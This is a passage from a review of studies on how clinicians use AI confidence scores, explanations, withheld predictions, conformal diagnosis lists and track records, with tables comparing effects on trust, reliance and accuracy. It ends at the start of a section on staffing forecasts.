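Without explanations, showing the AI's confidence as a percentage made students less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. The gain in accuracy on wrong advice was larger than the loss on right advice, but the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the percentages changed how students responded to both good and bad advice.

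Students trusted the AI less when it gave percentages instead of definite advice. Before seeing each recommendation, they predicted how much more certain it would make them, and the researchers turned this prediction into a trust score from 0 to 1. Without explanations, the score averaged about 0.85 for definite advice and 0.70 for percentages. Students also relied on the AI less when it gave percentages. Khanna and colleagues measured this by calculating how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. When the advice was wrong and had no explanation, 76% of changes after definite advice would have been justified only if the AI had been more accurate than it was, compared with 64% of changes after percentages. Adding an explanation raised the figure for percentages to 76% and hardly changed the figure for definite advice.

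Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make explanations more harmful, but their results fit a simpler conclusion, that a persuasive explanation removes much of the caution that percentages create. When the advice was wrong, an explanation lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if they saw percentages and by 3.1 points if they saw a definite recommendation. However, students who saw percentages were more accurate without an explanation, so they had more accuracy to lose. Even with an explanation, they did slightly better on wrong advice (11.6%) than students who saw a definite recommendation with no explanation (10.4%).

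The percentages may also have helped for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. They were shown with a second drug, which was presumably sometimes right when the AI's first choice was wrong. Adding a group that saw two ranked drugs without percentages would have shown whether the second drug explained the benefit.

No group did as well as the AI alone. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's recommended drug would have averaged about 73%. Khanna and colleagues also calculate that showing explanations only when the AI is very confident would help more than always showing them. The confidence score would then be useful even if students never saw it, but the experiment did not test this.

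### Radiologists who saw probabilities

The largest experiment with qualified clinicians also found no average gain, for a different reason. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote readings. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from a chest X-ray alone, or from the X-ray plus the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Each radiologist worked in all four settings, in varying order. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

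The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates towards its figures but did not improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did improve it. With the AI's probabilities, the radiologists became more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. AI assistance also improved performance when radiologists were unsure of their own reading and worsened it when they were confident.

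Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to correlation neglect. The radiologists also gave the AI's advice too little weight, but in the researchers' model this only reduces the benefit of the advice, whereas correlation neglect can make a decision worse than it would be without the AI.

Even an uncertain probability can mislead in this way. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist and the AI each put one patient's risk at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The risk is still 30%, but a radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent would put the risk at 62% and might diagnose pneumonia.

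Every AI prediction in this experiment was a probability. The experiment compared showing radiologists these probabilities with showing them no AI prediction, so it can't show whether a plain label ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") would have done better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. A less drastic option is selective prediction, which withholds the uncertain predictions that did harm here.

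### A confidence score without an explanation

Developers often put an explanation beside the confidence score, but a large experiment on skin disease suggests that clinicians may do better without the explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, tested primary care physicians and lay people. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), reports 153 physicians and 623 lay people. The physicians listed possible diagnoses for images of skin conditions, while the lay people judged whether moles were cancerous.

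According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others saw similar images, a heat map of the influential regions, or an explanation written by a language model. Clinicians performed best without an explanation, and they resisted wrong advice better than lay people. Lay people were more accurate with every type of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. The written explanations increased their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague ones more convincing.

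Explanations raised the medical students' average accuracy, which seems to contradict this, but the students knew less than the AI and so gained by deferring to it, much as the lay people did. Students whose first answer was right had little to gain from an explanation, and when the AI was wrong, an explanation cut the share of points they left on the correct drug from 36% to 21%. Orson Xu, the skin study's lead author, told MIT in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner, but these results suggest that the danger is at least as real for experts.

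None of the displays that HospiMedica lists showed a prediction without a confidence score. So the study suggests that clinicians who have a score don't also need an explanation, but it doesn't show that the score itself helped them. People relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, so the researchers suggest having users commit to an initial diagnosis first.

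### An accuracy figure and traffic lights

The clearest improvement comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in June 2026. In their earlier trial, advice with planted errors lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by 14 points. In the new trial, 72 physicians trained to use AI worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

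One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. The percentage was the average of ratings by three language models from different companies. According to the trial's registration, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that also produced ChatGPT's recommendations.

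Under the plan, the light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, an average rating of 80% would produce a red light and one of 95% an orange light.

Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). That gain is about half the loss that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 15 points on each.

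All physicians in the second group saw both the accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial can't show which helped. The accuracy figure might have made physicians more careful with every recommendation by reminding them that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The lights might have directed their attention to the flawed recommendations, which is what a confidence signal is supposed to do. Qazi and colleagues would have needed two more groups, one with only the accuracy figure and one with only the lights, to tell these explanations apart. The registered outcomes also do not include trust or a direct measure of reliance.

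The lights may have been more reliable in the trial than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors. A capable model can often detect an error inserted into otherwise sound advice. A model's natural mistakes are harder for other models to detect, because models from different companies tend to make the same ones, as Ding found outside medicine. In a hospital, all three models might therefore give a wrong recommendation a high rating. A trial with ChatGPT's own errors would test the lights better.

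### Why the results differ

One reason is that the advice was wrong in half of Qazi and colleagues' cases, but in only about a fifth to a quarter of those in the breast-cancer, pharmacy and medical-student experiments. A display that makes people more cautious looks better when there are more errors to catch. In the medical-student experiment, percentages without explanations lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on cases where the AI was right and raised it by 7.8 points where it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, percentages would raise average accuracy by about 2 points with an AI that was wrong half the time, and lower it by almost 3 points with one that was wrong 5% of the time. The two effects balance when the AI is wrong in about 30% of cases, which is close to the rate in the experiment.

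The relative skill of the clinician and the AI matters for a similar reason. In the melanoma, medical-student and radiology experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the average participant, so extra caution would not help much unless people did better than the AI on the cases where it was uncertain. The gain in the 100-case example of the ideal clinician depended on this condition, which none of these experiments was designed to create.

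The signals also differed in quality. The pharmacists' histogram showed high certainty when the AI accepted the wrong pill, and the melanoma wording described visual features instead of the diagnosis, so neither gave clinicians a good way to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Qazi and colleagues' lights rated each complete recommendation, which is closer to what a physician needs to know. The format may matter too, since a red light is harder to overlook than the phrase "some evidence", but no experiment here compared formats for the same signal.

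The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The pharmacists rated their trust after learning whether the bottle was right, so their ratings partly reflect the AI's latest success or failure. The medical students' trust score was a prediction they made before seeing the advice, while the dermatologists rated their trust in a particular diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues gave physicians credit in their reasoning score for considering evidence against a diagnosis, so a physician who checked the advice more carefully could score higher even with the same final diagnosis.

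Small samples explain some of the rest. The breast-cancer study had 28 participants and the pharmacy study had 15 in each group, so a non-significant result in either is weak evidence that a display has no effect. Even in the 72-physician trial, the true gain could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large. The melanoma result is more precise, and a difference in trust of more than about 0.3 points on the 10-point scale is unlikely, at least for the wording tested.

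The table compares the results for each outcome. A dash marks an outcome that the comparison does not settle.

| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians, breast ultrasound | Low or high score against no score, on different images | Lower with low scores; no clear change with high ones | Less agreement with low scores | Unclear, because the p-values look wrong |
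| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians, melanoma | Explanation and confidence wording against the diagnosis alone | 6.95 for confident and 6.96 for uncertain predictions | Agreement up 2.4 points with the whole package | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 pharmacists, checking pills | Histogram against no histogram | Final trust higher (one-tailed p = 0.04); average trust not significantly different | – | – |
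| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students, choosing drugs | Percentages against definite advice, with and without explanations | Lower with percentages | Lower with percentages, but explanations removed most of the difference on wrong advice | Higher when the AI was wrong, lower when it was right; no overall gain |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists, chest X-rays | AI probabilities against no AI | – | Estimates moved towards the AI, but by too little on average | No average gain; better when the AI was confident, worse when it was uncertain |
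| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians, skin conditions | Confidence alone against confidence with explanations | – | Higher when explanations came before the user's own assessment | Best without an explanation |
| Qazi and colleagues | 72 physicians, written cases | Accuracy figure and traffic lights against recommendations alone | – | – | Reasoning score up 7.6 points (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9) |

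## Experiments with withheld predictions, answer sets and track records

When a tool shows a confidence score, clinicians must decide what to do with a doubtful prediction. Designers can instead hide the prediction, replace it with a list of possible diagnoses, or show how often the model was right about similar patients. The best experiment on hidden predictions tested hospital clinicians, but the best ones on lists and track records tested members of the public, so those results may not carry over to medicine.

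### Hiding doubtful predictions

Selective prediction needs a rule for which predictions to hide, and the simplest is a confidence cut-off. With a cut-off of 80%, the software would show a pneumonia diagnosis that has 91% confidence, but for one that has 62% it would show only a message that the model abstains. A higher cut-off hides more errors, but it also hides more correct predictions and leaves clinicians with more cases to judge unaided.

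Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation. They collect diagnoses that clinicians made without AI and assume that clinicians would make the same ones whenever the model abstains. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that earlier research had not modelled how abstention affects the accuracy of the person who takes over. In its experiment, on a conservation task, abstention reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. But participants saw either the whole AI output or none of it, while a clinical tool may make several predictions about one patient and hide only some of them.

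Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this situation at the University of Michigan. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. About three-quarters were physicians, and the rest were mostly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

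The clinicians saw each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated how likely each condition was and chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant it predicted the condition.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which a hospital could not do. Of the AI's 135 predictions, they hid 28 with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 had an average accuracy of 91%, so clinicians still saw roughly ten wrong predictions, but this method probably filtered out errors far better than a confidence cut-off would. It let the researchers study how clinicians react to abstention separately from how well the software chooses when to abstain.

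Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one of the 28 bad predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the bad predictions, and before continuing they had to confirm that this message meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

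For the conditions with bad predictions, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the bad prediction and 64% when the software hid it. Hiding the predictions therefore prevented most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy. It did not reduce the benefit of the good predictions, which raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 76% to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and to 83% in the group for which the software hid some.

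### More missed treatments

The similar totals for no AI and abstention conceal a change in the kind of error. Without AI, clinicians missed 39% of the diagnoses that were present. When the model abstained, they missed 46%, although this difference was not statistically significant. The change was clearer for treatments:

| Treatment decisions on the conditions with bad predictions | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Model abstained |
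|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, though the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated, though the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians failed to treat 31 of every 100 conditions that needed treatment when they worked without AI and 42 when the model abstained, a significant increase. A simulation would have assumed 31 in both cases. Abstention removed the unnecessary treatments that bad predictions had caused, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients, because delaying antibiotics can be dangerous in a severe infection.

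They suggest that some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, despite the check at the start. Another possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, the clinician will think of heart failure first. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17).

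Abstention by a real tool also differs from having no AI because the doctor still gets information. If the tool abstains whenever its score is close to the cut-off, the doctor can infer that the model scored the patient as borderline and reasonably take that into account. The doctor also sees the tool's other predictions for the same patient.

The evidence for the rise in missed treatments has some weaknesses. The researchers' registered plan named diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, but a revised version of the paper focuses mainly on treatment decisions. The cases without AI also always came first, so some of the difference might come from fatigue or haste later in the survey. That would fit the nearly equal rates of missed treatment in the two AI groups. For conditions with good predictions, though, the rate of missed treatment was 11% to 13% in the later cases and 15% in the early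 ones, which makes fatigue or haste a less likely explanation. The only randomised comparison is between the two AI groups, but the main statistical tests compare each group with the cases without AI.

Experience with AI may reduce missed treatments under abstention. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher under abstention than without AI, compared with only 2 points higher among those who had used one. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. If experience is the cause, hospitals could reduce missed treatments by training staff before introducing such a tool.

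Hiding predictions would probably also do more harm with a real filter. In the Michigan experiment the hidden predictions were almost worthless, so clinicians lost nothing by not seeing them. But a filter that hides a calibrated model's predictions below 80% confidence would hide many that are right 60% or 70% of the time. In the online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people did slightly better on uncertain cases when they saw the AI's prediction. This suggests that hiding predictions is only worthwhile if the software can identify those that are worse than merely uncertain.

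### Lists of possible diagnoses

When conformal prediction is used with a classifier, it lists every diagnosis whose probability is above a cut-off. Suppose that a cut-off of 15% puts the correct diagnosis on the list for 90% of patients, and three patients arrive with chest pain (the figures are invented):

| Patient | Heart attack | Lung clot | Pneumonia | Acid reflux | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
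| A | 92% | 4% | 3% | 1% | Heart attack |
| B | 12% | 48% | 34% | 6% | Lung clot, pneumonia |
| C | 28% | 22% | 20% | 30% | All four |

A longer list means the model is more uncertain. Lists also get longer when they must be more certain to contain the right answer, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes. If the clinic wanted 95% coverage and the cut-off fell to 10%, patient B's list would also include heart attack.

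Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They recruited 450 members of the public online and gave each of them one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, one group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task, and participants knew this figure. They did not see probabilities or the model's ranking of the answers.

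People with conformal lists were more accurate than those with lists of three in all three tasks, and more accurate than those without help. In the emotion task, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for the group with lists of three. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and longer lists marked the cases that were harder for the model. To test the effect of length, the researchers gave a new group conformal lists averaging 2.8 answers for the emotion task, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

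Much of the benefit came from lists with a single answer, which are in effect confident recommendations. The experiment had no group that saw the model's top answer with a confidence score, so it can't show whether a list is better than the display it would replace. In the emotion and name tasks, people with lists were less accurate than the model's first choice, so they would have done better if they had been shown that answer and copied it.

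Clinicians may get less from these lists than the public did. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no clearly best way for a decision-maker to use one. Patient B's list omits the 34% probability of pneumonia, and a patient with an 80% chance of a lung clot and a 16% chance of pneumonia would get the same list. A doctor who gives antibiotics when the risk of pneumonia is above 25% should treat only patient B, but she can't tell the two patients apart using the list alone.

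Medical experts may also find some of the listed answers implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists that conformal prediction produced for cervical cell images with the categories several experts had chosen for the same images. The lists reliably included the true category but often added unlikely ones. An expert can dismiss these, but a less experienced reader might order a test to rule them out.

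A prototype that predicts whether a lung cancer patient will respond to treatment avoids some of these problems by showing the probabilities as well as the list. The list can contain "response", "no response" or both. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* explains that a list with both means the measurements aren't enough to predict whether the patient will respond. The doctor should then monitor the patient more closely or order more tests, and should not change the treatment because of the list.

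None of this shows how clinicians perform with conformal lists. The closest evidence comes from the medical students who saw an AI's top two drugs with percentages, but those lists always had two drugs, so their length did not reflect the AI's uncertainty.

Cresswell and colleagues also describe earlier proposals that let users choose only from the list. This would stop a clinician from choosing a wrong diagnosis that the model has excluded. It would also guarantee an error whenever the correct diagnosis is not on the list, which happens in one case in ten at 90% coverage.

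### The model's record on similar cases

A hospital can also tell clinicians how often a model has been right, either for all patients ("correct in 80% of cases") or only for those who resemble the current one ("correct in 62% of similar cases"). A figure for similar cases could reveal a weakness that the model's confidence scores don't show. For instance, if a model tends to mistake heart failure for pneumonia in patients over 85, its record in that group would be poor even if it reported high confidence for each patient.

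Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a study of 272 people. They report that showing people the AI's performance on similar cases improved their decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. They found the record of similar cases especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, and they recommend such records to designers of clinical tools.

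The 272 people were US adults recruited online, not clinicians. The original experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), asked them to guess whether Californians in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants saw details such as age, education and working hours, practised on 10 people and then judged 40 more for a bonus. After each guess, they learned whether they were right. The AI was correct for 80% of the people.

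To produce the records, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict when the AI would be wrong. Each end point of the tree is a group of similar people, and the screen showed the share of that group for whom the AI had been right. The results were as follows:

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
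| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The record on similar cases helped, but an ordinary confidence score helped at least as much, which the summary of the 2026 paper omits. Both groups also scored slightly higher than the AI's 80%. This is another case in which the displays changed decisions but had no significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the AI.

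The more important result for clinicians concerns the AI's mistakes. Each participant saw eight wrong predictions. Four came with a low confidence score or a poor record, which was a fair warning, and four with a misleadingly high figure. From the published regression results, it is possible to estimate how often a typical participant agreed with the AI:

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
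|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 93% | 62% | 84% |
| Prediction and confidence | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction and record on similar people | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Both displays made people less likely to accept AI errors that carried a warning and more likely to accept errors that didn't. These effects roughly cancelled out, and nearly all the improvement in scores came from people agreeing with the AI more often when it was right. People accepted misleadingly confident errors slightly less often with the record than with the confidence score, but the difference was not significant. They accepted these errors more often with the record than with the prediction alone. The claim that the record was especially valuable for confident errors is therefore hard to reconcile with the original data.

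The experiment also could not test the main reason for preferring a record, which is that it can show a prediction is unreliable even when the confidence score is high. The researchers chose people for whom the confidence score and the record were either both above 80% or both below it. A better test would include cases in which one is high and the other is low, such as the patients over 85 in the example above.

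A hospital would need to calculate the track record from patients the developers did not use for training. The income model was right about 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones, so a record based on training cases could overstate a model's accuracy. The hospital would also need enough similar patients with known outcomes. With only ten, eight correct predictions would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Someone would also have to decide which patients count as similar, which is the reference class problem again.

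Adding the user's own track record may help more. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in each case, then used the estimates to change what the person saw or the order of the steps. People alone were right 72% of the time, and the AI alone 70%. Showing people the AI's confidence score left their accuracy at 72%, but all three versions that used both estimates did better than either the person or the AI alone, as decision theory would predict. However, many clinicians might object to software that records their mistakes.

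A related display shows similar images instead of a success rate. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. Some X-rays came with an AI diagnosis and four images that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that condition. The examples were meant to let physicians compare them with the patient's X-ray and notice if they didn't match.

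When the AI was right, physicians were correct 69% of the time with the examples, 64% with the diagnosis alone and 45% without AI. The five-point difference between the examples and the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, physicians were correct 27% of the time in both cases, so the examples did not help them catch errors. They did no better on those X-rays without AI (24%), which suggests that the images were hard and that the wrong advice did little extra harm.

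### Accuracy, workload and confident errors

No study has compared the three approaches on the same task. Withholding predictions brought clinicians back to about the accuracy they had without AI, but only in the cases where the software withheld them. Answer sets and track records made members of the public more accurate than they were alone, on tasks where the model was usually right. A hospital can't conclude from this that answer sets are better than withholding predictions, because the public had more to gain from following the model.

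Abstention creates the most obvious extra work. The Michigan filter hid about a fifth of the predictions, but these involved 23 of the 45 patients, so clinicians would have to make at least one unaided judgement for about half their patients. The delay may be small, since the typical clinician took 20 minutes to finish the survey with abstentions and 19 without. Answer sets had no consistent effect on speed. They clearly saved time when people classified names, but when people classified emotions, the group without help was the fastest. Behzad and colleagues considered showing people the whole decision tree behind the track record, but decided it would overwhelm them and showed one extra percentage instead.

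All three approaches are weakest when the model is confidently wrong. A confidence cut-off would still show such an error, and clinicians might trust it more because they know the tool withholds predictions when it is unsure. The Michigan experiment could not measure this because its filter used the correct diagnoses to remove most errors, regardless of the model's confidence. In the fact-checking experiment, people also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

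When a model is confidently wrong, its conformal list is short and omits the correct diagnosis. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people chose an answer from the conformal list 92% to 99% of the time, close to how often the list contained the right answer. These similar rates don't establish that reliance was well calibrated, because they don't show whether people rejected the list when it was wrong. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with lists tended to do worse than people without help.

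A track record on similar cases is the only one of the three that could in principle expose a confident error, because it is based on the model's past results rather than its current confidence. This works only if the model has made the same kind of mistake before, on patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. There may be no such record for a new scanner or an unusual patient, and building one for dementia forecasts would take years of follow-up.

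## What clinicians say in interviews, surveys and design studies

An experiment can show that clinicians follow a model less often when it displays percentages, but usually not why. Interviewing clinicians while they look at a display can reveal what they think it means, what they would do next and what information they find lacking, as well as misreadings that an average score would hide. But interviews can't show whether a display improves decisions, because there is no similar group without the display. The samples are also small, and clinicians who agree to take part may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Surveys reach more people but usually ask about imagined cases.

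### Sources of uncertainty in critical care

For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2021), Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues interviewed five cardiac critical-care clinicians at a children's hospital. They asked about a model, not yet in clinical use, that uses heart rate, blood pressure and other bedside measurements to continuously estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. The clinicians saw three hand-drawn charts of the predicted risk. The plain baseline, errorCloud, showed the risk and its error. errorBlob used space to emphasise the parts of the forecast with low uncertainty, and errorFade used colour to emphasise the parts with high uncertainty.

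All five clinicians preferred errorCloud at first. But when they discussed how it might affect their plans for a patient, they talked mainly about the risk score. With errorBlob, all five talked about how the score related to its uncertainty. They distrusted errorFade because the changing colour reminded them of a faulty monitor.

The five clinicians were wary of the model's predictions at any level of uncertainty and wanted to know which measurements had caused the uncertainty. Harrigan and colleagues had expected their trust to depend on how uncertain the model was. The clinicians were used to gaps in the data, and four of them said they gave a prediction less weight when they knew of a problem such as a sensor lead that had fallen off. The researchers conclude that showing the sources of uncertainty may matter more for trust than showing its amount. They base this on what the five clinicians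 asked for and did not compare displays with and without the sources.

The amount of uncertainty also made little difference to what the clinicians said they would do. If the predicted risk was rising, they said they would check on the patient however uncertain the score was. This makes sense for a quick look at a child whose heart may stop, because an unnecessary check does very little harm, but it would make less sense for an operation.

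Harrigan and colleagues also suggest that a trustworthy model is uncertain when the clinician is. Clinicians might like such a model, but it would add little to their own judgment, as with the AI in the 100-case example that did poorly on the same patients as clinician B.

### How five psychologists came to trust a model

Psychologists in a Danish study also judged a model by comparing it with their own reasoning. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine people who screen applicants to an online therapy clinic. The model uses questionnaire answers to choose between treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. It runs 100 times with dropout, and a screen shows the resulting probabilities for each treatment as a violin plot. Below the plots, the screen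 lists the answers that count for and against each treatment.

The psychologists tried the model on four fictitious patients while thinking aloud. Kelly and colleagues describe four stages in how they came to trust it:

- They considered what they might gain from it, mainly faster and more consistent screening.
- They examined the plots and explanations to see whether its reasoning made sense.
- They weighed the risk of relying on it for a particular patient.
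- They decided when, and with what safeguards, they would use it.

The violin plots were important in the second and third stages. The researchers defined "confidence" as the probability of a prediction and "uncertainty" as the width of the plot. Participants often confused the two terms, but they could usually tell from the plots which treatment was most probable and how uncertain the prediction was. One participant said that a probability of 70% might be enough if the uncertainty was low, and that the whole team should review a patient if the plots overlapped too much.

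One fictitious patient was afraid of bridges and heights but scored low on all the questionnaires. Several clinicians missed that he had answered "yes" to a question about having a phobia until the model recommended treatment for a specific phobia.

The clinicians might let the model send clear cases straight to an interview, but they did not want it to reject applicants or make diagnoses. All five also objected that the model could not read what patients had written in their own words, which might reveal a risk of suicide or a problem that the clinic doesn't treat.

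The four stages may partly reflect the order of the interviews, which began with attitudes to AI, moved on to the patients and ended with trust. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small. A more serious problem is that the psychologists had no accuracy figures and judged the model largely by whether it agreed with them. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it," but then wondered whether both might be wrong. That worry was reasonable, because the model was trained on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists. It may have learned any mistake they tend to make, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that either is right.

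### What clinicians want to know before they act

When asked about AI tools in general, clinicians don't necessarily ask for more information about uncertainty. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the training data included and left out, so that they could judge whether the model suited the patient in front of them. They also wanted performance figures that relate to treatment decisions, specific warnings about misuse, and a short summary with further detail on request.

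The AI experts proposed an uncertainty band to show when a patient was an unusual case for the model, while the clinicians asked when a result was "good enough" to base a treatment on. One clinician said they could work out what a performance measure meant but not whether a given value was good. The clinicians also disagreed about safeguards. Some experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients unlike those in the training data, but some clinicians thought they should decide this themselves. Others expected colleagues to ignore pop-up warnings.

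In November 2026, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues published a second analysis of the same interviews, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. They question an assumption behind their earlier work, that clinicians will use AI safely if they receive more and better information. Sociologists call this the deficit model because it blames mistrust of a technology on a lack of knowledge. The new analysis focuses more on what clinicians can do with a prediction. The clinicians wanted to know how much weight to give a prediction relative to their own judgement, and some saw little value in a tool that only repeated what they already knew.

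Some clinicians learned how a tool behaved by changing its inputs. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This quickly shows how much the prediction depends on age, but it could also make an uncertainty display misleading, because any interval shown would apply to 70-year-olds and the doctor would get no warning from the software that the patient might not resemble them.

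Most of the clinicians felt unable to check a model themselves, so they relied on its developers and the bodies that approve such tools. The clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertain or incorrect output. One wanted models tested in something like the phased trials used for new drugs. If a hospital displays "low confidence" without saying whether to order a test, ask a colleague or ignore the prediction, the doctor is still responsible for the outcome but has little help deciding what to do.

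The interviewers showed participants three ways of documenting a model, but no predictions for actual patients. They also did not design their questions to explore responsibility or experimentation. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what clinicians want in general than of how they would respond to a specific uncertain prediction.

### Accuracy and familiarity

If clinicians can't check a model themselves, they may judge it by other cues. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI tools in 16 hypothetical scenarios. The scenarios varied eight features, and a statistical model estimated how much each one changed the ratings. The estimated effects (β) included these:

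| Feature of the scenario | Effect on trust (β) |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement within the clinical team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

Ríos-Díaz divides the features into three "outcome signals", such as accuracy, and five "process signals", such as familiarity and supervision. The process signals account for 80.3% of the total effect. This is partly because there are more of them, since five of eight equally influential features would account for 62.5%. The size of each effect also depends on how much the scenarios varied the feature. For example, changing accuracy from 85% to 90% would probably affect trust less than changing it from 60% to 95%.

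Even so, the gap between 0.71 and 0.10 is large. It suggests that clinicians might come to trust a tool because they are used to its screen and their colleagues accept it, whether or not it is accurate. In a real hospital, however, these cues may be informative, because colleagues who have used a tool for a year may know about faults missing from its official accuracy figure.

The participants made no decisions about real patients, so the ratings don't show whether they would have followed the advice. The eight features did not include the model's confidence in a particular prediction. A clinician might take a 55% confidence score for the patient at hand seriously, even after paying little attention to the model's overall accuracy of 90%. In the online income experiment, people's decisions improved when they saw the AI's confidence in each case but not when they saw only its overall accuracy.

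### Uncertainty in staffing forecasts

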